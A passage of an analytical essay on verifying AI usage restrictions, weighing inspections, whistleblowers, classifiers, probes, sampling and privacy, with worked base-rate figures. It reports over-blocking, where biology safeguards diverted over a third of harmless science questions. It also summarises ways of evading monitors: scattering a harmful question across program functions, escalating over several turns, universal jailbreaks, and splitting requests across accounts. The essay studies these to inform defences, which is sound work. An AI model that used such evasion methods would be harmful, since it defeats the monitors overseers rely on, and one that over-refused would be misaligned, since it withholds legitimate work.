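Baker and colleagues combine these methods into a larger scheme for states that distrust each other. A state would declare its large AI computing clusters and what it used them for. The other side would check whether the declared uses were real and complied with the rules, whether the declared clusters did any undeclared work, and whether any clusters were hidden. These checks would draw on six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

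The scheme covers activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. The agency's capacity of 12 billion tokens a month is about 4,600 tokens a second, which a few modern servers could probably handle. Its entire deployment would therefore fall below the threshold, and one official's searches would be far too small to notice. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small deployments could fall within the measurement error of physical sensors, and that whistleblowers and interviews may also fail because so few people need to know about such deployments. They think chip features and network taps might work at that scale, but both still have unsolved technical problems.

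Scher and Thiergart also regard monitoring every use of a model as difficult. They rate the feasibility of each mechanism and estimate how long it would take to develop:

| Mechanism | What it could contribute | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that run beside the model | Check that known use follows the rules | Medium | 1–2 years |
| Sensors for chip activity | Show how busy known chips are | High | 1–3 years |
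| Secure processors attached to AI chips (FlexHEG) | Check what each chip runs, and restrict it | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reveal violations of many kinds | High | Under 1 year |
| Staff interviews | Reveal violations of many kinds | High | Under 1 year |

These estimates date from November 2024 and assume strong political support, so they do not predict when any of the mechanisms will be available. Baker and colleagues found that, as of early 2025, most of the research problems they list were receiving little or no work. The main exception was the FlexHEG approach, which received $4.1 million in grants in 2024.

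Both reports assume an adversary with the resources of a state. Scher and Thiergart expect many of the mechanisms to work for domestic regulation too, but leave open which would be most useful there. They argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. A regulator should be able to arrange such access more easily than a foreign government could, because a contract or statute can give the regulator the right to enter the building.

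### Inspections and whistleblowers

An inspector in the agency's server room can count the machines, compare them with the purchase records and check that each one capable of running the model has a recorder. This could expose a second copy of the model on an undeclared server, and the inspector would not need to estimate power or utilisation. Cameras and tamper-evident seals can show whether somebody moved or altered equipment between visits. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin immediately if inspectors had access.

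Inspections depend on the verifier knowing where to go. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden sites as a supplement to other methods. A small model on a laptop would be harder to find than a data centre. A financial audit can help detect the use of other suppliers' models, because a subscription usually leaves an invoice, but it would miss free services and anything officials bought with their own money.

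People who work at the agency could know about all three kinds of unlogged use. They may also have useful evidence without knowing of any violation. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees what their employer has declared about their work and asking whether it is accurate. For instance, a technician might notice that the declaration lists four servers when she maintains five.

To protect whistleblowers, the employer would regularly send all relevant staff to an office that the verifier controls. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the employer couldn't identify a whistleblower by how long they stayed. Rewards can encourage people to come forward, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission reported awarding about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. Rewards can also encourage false accusations, which is a reason to pay only after independent confirmation.

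A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If each person who knew had an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the probability of at least one report would be 99.4 percent with 100 people and 14 percent with three. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an organisation that plans a violation will choose people it expects to stay silent. If the official acted alone, searching for the councillor on a private account, there might be nobody else to report it.

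## Why one sensor cannot verify conditions on a general-purpose system

A single sensor can verify a condition if the forbidden state has one measurable sign that no permitted state shares. Breath alcohol is close to such a sign for the interlock. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* gives a clearer example from arms control. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had an identical first stage, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures. The article argues that AI offers no comparable signal, and that a civilian model and a military one can look the same.

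Better sensors would not fully solve this, because a sensor gives the same reading for any two uses that are identical in everything it measures. The press officer and the official tracking the councillor can send the same words to the same model. If 50 officials send that request and one of them is tracking her, a classifier that reads only the text must flag all 50 or none. It can catch offenders who reveal their purpose, for instance by asking how to follow somebody without her noticing, but those will mostly be the careless ones.

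### Three bans that depend on facts outside the request

Condition (c) shares this problem with the two bans at the centre of the Pentagon dispute.

| Ban | A request that could be permitted or forbidden | The fact that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking named individuals | "Summarise the councillor's public appearances since January" | Why the official wants the summary |
| Mass surveillance | "Match these names to addresses" | How many people the search covers, and what happens to the matches |
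| Autonomous weapons | "Identify the vehicles in this image" | Whether a person decides before a weapon fires |

Mass surveillance is partly a matter of scale. A benefits office that matches one name to an address is doing ordinary work, but matching a million names could be surveillance or the preparation of an electoral roll. For autonomous weapons, the distinction depends on what happens after the model answers, so the log contains the same image, question and answer whether an analyst studies the result or a weapon fires because of it.

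Legitimate and harmful uses overlap even where the content itself is dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Someone developing a weapon can present the work as this kind of research.

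### Use spread over many entries

An official could compile a record of the councillor's movements without asking for one directly, by sending 30 requests, each about a different public event, and combining the answers herself. She could also divide the requests among several colleagues' accounts, or use one supplier's model to recognise faces in photographs and another's to draw up the timeline. No single log entry, and perhaps no single log, would then show the tracking.

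People who attack AI safeguards already split requests in this way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who scattered the words of a harmful question among several functions in a program, then told the model to reassemble and answer it. Anthropic's earlier safeguards checked the request and the answer separately. The researchers replaced them with a classifier that reads both together, and testers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt. That comparison rests on only 13 weaknesses under the old design and 2 under the new one. The new classifier reads only one conversation at a time.

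Conversations that become harmful gradually are also harder to catch. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested ways of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 8.6 percent of short attacks and 13.5 percent of those that escalated over several turns. They also tested *probes*, small programs that read the internal activity of the model they protect and need very little compute. The probe they selected missed 8.6 percent of the short attacks and 26 percent of the escalating ones.

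Detecting a pattern across conversations requires analysing whole accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that look for such patterns, and says that software or people may further review accounts above certain risk thresholds. Its description of this enforcement does not state how many accounts OpenAI reviewed or how many it found to be misusing the model, so an outsider cannot judge how well the enforcement works.

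Anthropic's Clio tool groups conversations by topic without showing analysts the individual texts. In December 2024, Anthropic reported that Clio had found a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Automated spam is repetitive, but an official's 30 questions about a councillor might not stand out among 10 million requests.

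Account-level analysis also requires knowing which requests belong together. OpenAI lets customers tag requests with an identifier for each end user. If the agency sends everything under one shared key without identifiers, the provider sees a single very busy user. If a pattern were split between two suppliers, neither would see all of it unless they pooled their records.

### How rare breaches produce mostly false alarms

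Suppose that 100 of the agency's 10 million requests in March breach condition (c). A classifier catches 95 percent of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. It flags 95 of the 100 breaches, along with

0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000

harmless requests. Only 95 of about 10,095 flags are correct, or 0.94 percent.

The general formula gives the share of flags that are correct, where b is the share of all requests that are forbidden, r is the share of forbidden requests that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags:

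rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b)).

If 1 in 100,000 requests is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, false alarms outnumber correct flags by about a hundred to one. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless requests.

The flags are still useful. A flagged request is about a thousand times as likely to be a breach as a request picked at random. At one minute each, a reader could go through all 10,095 flagged requests in 168 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. But a flag alone is very weak evidence against the official who sent the request, and reading the text may not show whether it was a breach if that depends on the request's purpose.

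The verifier also cannot infer much from the total. If the agency had committed no breaches, the classifier would still have flagged about 10,000 requests. Even if false alarms occurred independently, their number would typically vary by about 100 from month to month by chance alone, so the verifier could easily miss 95 extra flags.

### Published error rates

An error rate of 0.1 percent is realistic for ordinary traffic, but the rate can be much higher for harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 paper on Anthropic's earlier safeguards, reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of questions from a general chemistry test and 26 percent from a graduate-level one. The following table compares these rates with later results.

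| Source | Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Forbidden requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers*, chemistry | 1.5% of easier questions, 26% of graduate-level ones | Not comparable |
| Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash, cybersecurity | 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts, 14% of harmless security questions | 8.6% of short attacks, 21% of attacks disguised as stories |
| Kramár and colleagues, selected probe, cybersecurity | 0.7% and 6.7% | 8.6% and 42% |
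| Cunningham and colleagues, weapons-related science | At most about 0.05% of real traffic | No overall rate |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 monitors | Not stated | 5.2% in biology, 19.4% in cybersecurity |

Anthropic's newer system flagged 0.05 percent of all queries in a month of real traffic. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false-positive rate could be lower. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this figure with the 0.38 percent published for the earlier system. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent, so most of the improvement did not come from the newest design.

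The higher rates matter more for condition (c). Suppose 200,000 of the agency's requests each month concern a named person for a legitimate reason. If a classifier wrongly flagged 14 percent of them, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with harmless security questions, it would raise 28,000 false alarms a month from this group alone. All the figures in the table concern science or cybersecurity, where the text often gives some sign of danger. A classifier for tracking people would probably do worse, since a request to track someone can look exactly like permitted work.

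The miss rates also depend on how hard someone tries to evade detection. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute unusual access to GPT-5.6's safeguards, including feedback that real attackers would not have. In every round of testing, the institute found *universal jailbreaks* for cybersecurity, which are methods of getting around the safeguards that work for many different requests, and it often developed them within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

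Published rates can change greatly depending on how one counts the results. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a system that can allow a request, deny it or refer it to a person. In the same test run, the system has a false-positive rate of either 11.70 or 1.51 percent and detects either 94.77 or 0.80 percent of attacks, depending on how one counts referrals.

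A refusal does not prove that a model recognised a hazard. *BioFirewall* (2026) tests whether models can screen genetic sequences for hazards. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76 percent of toxin sequences and 6.6 percent of harmless ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83 percent of toxin sequences and 38 percent of harmless ones. Counting refusals as detections raises the measured detection rate about tenfold.

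An error rate may also fall because the rules changed. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that its newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60 percent fewer false positives than before, partly because the company now lets users search for software vulnerabilities. A contract that sets a maximum error rate should therefore specify the test requests, the rules for judging them, and how to count refusals and referrals.

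### What a second sensor adds

If the agency adds a second classifier with the same error rates, and the two make their errors independently, the second will also flag 95 percent of the 95 breaches the first one caught, or about 90. Both will flag only about 10 harmless requests, so about nine in ten of the requests flagged by both are breaches.

The gain from a second classifier depends almost entirely on whether its errors are independent of the first one's. Both classifiers process the same text, so if one misclassifies a press officer's question as tracking, the other may too. The table shows the effect of the second classifier repeating some of the first one's false alarms, assuming that their misses remain independent.

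| Rule | Breaches flagged, out of 100 | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Both must flag, second repeats 1% of false alarms | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Both must flag, second repeats 10% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Both must flag, second repeats 50% | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
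| Either may flag, independent errors | Nearly 100 | 20,000 | 0.5% |

Even a small overlap in false alarms removes much of the gain from adding a second classifier. If the second classifier repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the verifier does little better than it did with one classifier and misses 10 breaches instead of 5.

Developers can reduce the overlap by using sensors that work differently. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 attempts to get around Anthropic's safeguards. The scores of two classifier models were more strongly correlated than those of a probe and a classifier model, although all were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. OpenAI likewise trains GPT-5.6 to refuse dangerous biology requests and trains its classifiers separately, so that the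 two safeguards are less likely to fail together. But no combination of text classifiers can distinguish between two requests with identical wording and context.

A second check can also discard true detections. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) studied network attack detection. In several designs, adding a Gemini model to review the alarms reduced false alarms but lowered the share of attacks detected from 53 percent to between 30 and 41 percent. In the recommended design, the first stage gave the reviewing model more of the evidence about each attack. False alarms then fell from 13.3 to 3.3 a day without losing any true detections.

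One way to limit these losses is to set a low flagging threshold on the first sensor and use the second to decide which flags to keep. In Anthropic's newer system, a probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier, and the system combines the two scores instead of requiring both to exceed a threshold. At that rate, the agency would send 550,000 requests a month to the second stage.

### What a random sample can rule out

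A verifier could instead ignore the classifiers and read a random sample of entries, which would also find breaches that no classifier can recognise. The formula for seeded test requests applies here too. If a sample of 3,000 contains no breach, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that breaches make up no more than about 0.1 percent of requests, which could still mean 10,000 breaches.

If the true number were 100, the sample would have only a 3 percent chance of including any of them. To rule out more than 100 breaches with the same confidence, the verifier would have to read about 300,000 entries, which would take 5,000 hours at a minute each. The calculation also assumes that readers recognise every breach they see. If they recognised only half, a clean sample of 3,000 would still be consistent with about 20,000 breaches.

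Sampling works better when the verifier samples only requests that a classifier has flagged. If the verifier reads 300 of the 10,095 flagged requests, it has about a 94 percent chance of reading at least one of the 95 breaches. The five breaches that the classifier missed are among the 9.99 million unflagged requests. Seeded test requests are a better way to estimate how many breaches the classifier misses, provided that they resemble real breaches.

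### Adding other kinds of evidence

Most of these limits come from relying on the text of requests. Other evidence can help, though each kind has its own weakness.

| Addition | What it could show about condition (c) | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Several text classifiers | Tracking requests that one classifier misses | They make the same mistakes on similar requests |
| Records of downstream actions | Whether an answer led to a meeting invitation or a file on the councillor | An official can copy the answer by hand |
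| Purpose declarations checked later | Whether the meeting that an official gave as a reason took place | A real meeting can serve as cover for tracking |
| Human review | Context that a classifier lacks | Reviewers are expensive, and still cannot see intent |

Records from downstream systems are probably the most useful addition because they capture a different fact, much as satellite positioning gives the tachograph a second source of motion data. For an autonomous weapon, records from the system that controls firing could show whether a person approved the target. The verifier would also need access to that system, which the operator may own.

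A purpose declaration is only a promise when an official writes it, but it can become evidence if it refers to something the verifier can check later. Instead of "press work", the official might have to enter "meeting with the councillor, 20 March". An inspector could then compare a sample of declarations with calendars and visitor records. This would not work for background research that leads to no event, and meetings sometimes get cancelled. Repeated declarations of meetings that never took place would still be a good reason to investigate an account.

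These records can also reduce false alarms. If 95 percent of the 10,000 harmless flagged requests match a real meeting or case file, but only 5 of the 95 breaches do, about 500 harmless requests and 90 breaches are left without a matching record. The share of flags that are correct rises from less than 1 percent to 15 percent, and one person could read all 590 requests in about ten hours.

Human review is practical only after this kind of narrowing. The layered prompt-injection defence sent 68.5 percent of traffic to a reviewer. At the agency, that would be 6.85 million requests a month, which would take about 700 full-time reviewers at one minute per request.

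### Rewriting conditions so that somebody can observe them

Narrow sensors can still be useful for verifying narrow conditions. A login record is good evidence of which accounts used the model, and a location check may be enough for a rule about where it runs. Help Net Security suggests monitoring the computing resources that states use for military AI, because these leave a measurable footprint. Such monitoring could help verify a limit on the amount of computing, but not on its purpose.

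The parties can therefore replace a condition about purpose with one about who uses the model, where it runs or what it can do. They might forbid *edge deployment*, which means running the model on a device in the field, such as a drone. OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon do this by allowing only cloud deployment. The parties might also limit the model to approved tools. Such rules are easier to verify, but they no longer forbid exactly what the parties wanted to prevent.

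| Aim | Observable rule | Harmful use it still allows | Harmless use it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons | No edge deployment | A weapon that sends images to the cloud and acts on the reply | A rescue drone that must work without a connection |
| No tracking of individuals | Approved tools only, with no search for people | An official who pastes in news reports by hand | A press officer who looks up the councillor's next event |
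| No mass surveillance | At most 50 named people per account per day | A search of 5,000 people divided among 100 accounts | A benefits office that checks 500 applicants |

Anthropic's biology safeguards show how a broad rule based on observable features can block harmless requests. The company launched its model Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked and sent to a less capable model, because a classifier can recognise biology more easily than an intention to build a weapon. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93 to 56 percent if the testers counted these requests as failures. The safeguards must therefore have diverted more than a third of the questions.

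In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and cut these diversions by about 85 percent in its own tests. The system still diverted work on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for their research. Anthropic and OpenAI also run access programmes for vetted researchers, which rely partly on who is asking instead of why. Vetting doesn't show what a researcher will do with an answer, and OpenAI keeps monitoring the users it has approved.

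Many rules may have no matching built-in control. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written in plain language for a coding agent, and found that only 4.4 percent had one. The study's automated classifier had estimated 16.6 percent. It caught every rule that human reviewers accepted as having a control, but about two thirds of its positive results were wrong. Because matching rules were rare, these errors inflated the estimate almost fourfold.

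Baker and colleagues similarly argue that, in international agreements, even if a verifier can confirm that a state follows a technical rule, somebody must separately establish that the rule serves its policy aim. An agency could prove convincingly that it uses only its approved tools and still track the councillor. The contract should therefore keep the original ban alongside the observable rule, so that the provider could still act if a whistleblower or a complaint revealed tracking by other means.

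### The privacy cost of monitoring more

Each additional source of evidence exposes more people to the monitoring system. With the single classifier, a reader would see about 10,000 harmless requests a month, many of them naming citizens. Checking declarations would add officials' calendars and visitor records. To detect tracking across accounts, the system might have to group requests by the person they mention, which would create much the same file on the councillor that condition (c) is supposed to prevent.

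Customers have already objected to wider monitoring. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of traffic on its most capable models, including Fable 5, which it said would let it look for patterns of misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. It revised the policy in September. The data now stays in cloud storage that the customer controls, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that automated systems still look for misuse, but their alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them.

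Sending alerts to the customer and letting it control the stored requests protects confidentiality. This could work well against a rogue employee or a stolen account, since the customer wants to stop both. It is much weaker if the condition binds the customer itself. If the customer were an agency tracking a councillor, for example, the agency would receive the alert and control the stored requests. To make the arrangement suitable for verification, the contract could require the system to send an independent custodian a hash of each alert, with its time and category, so that the agency could not delete the alert unnoticed.
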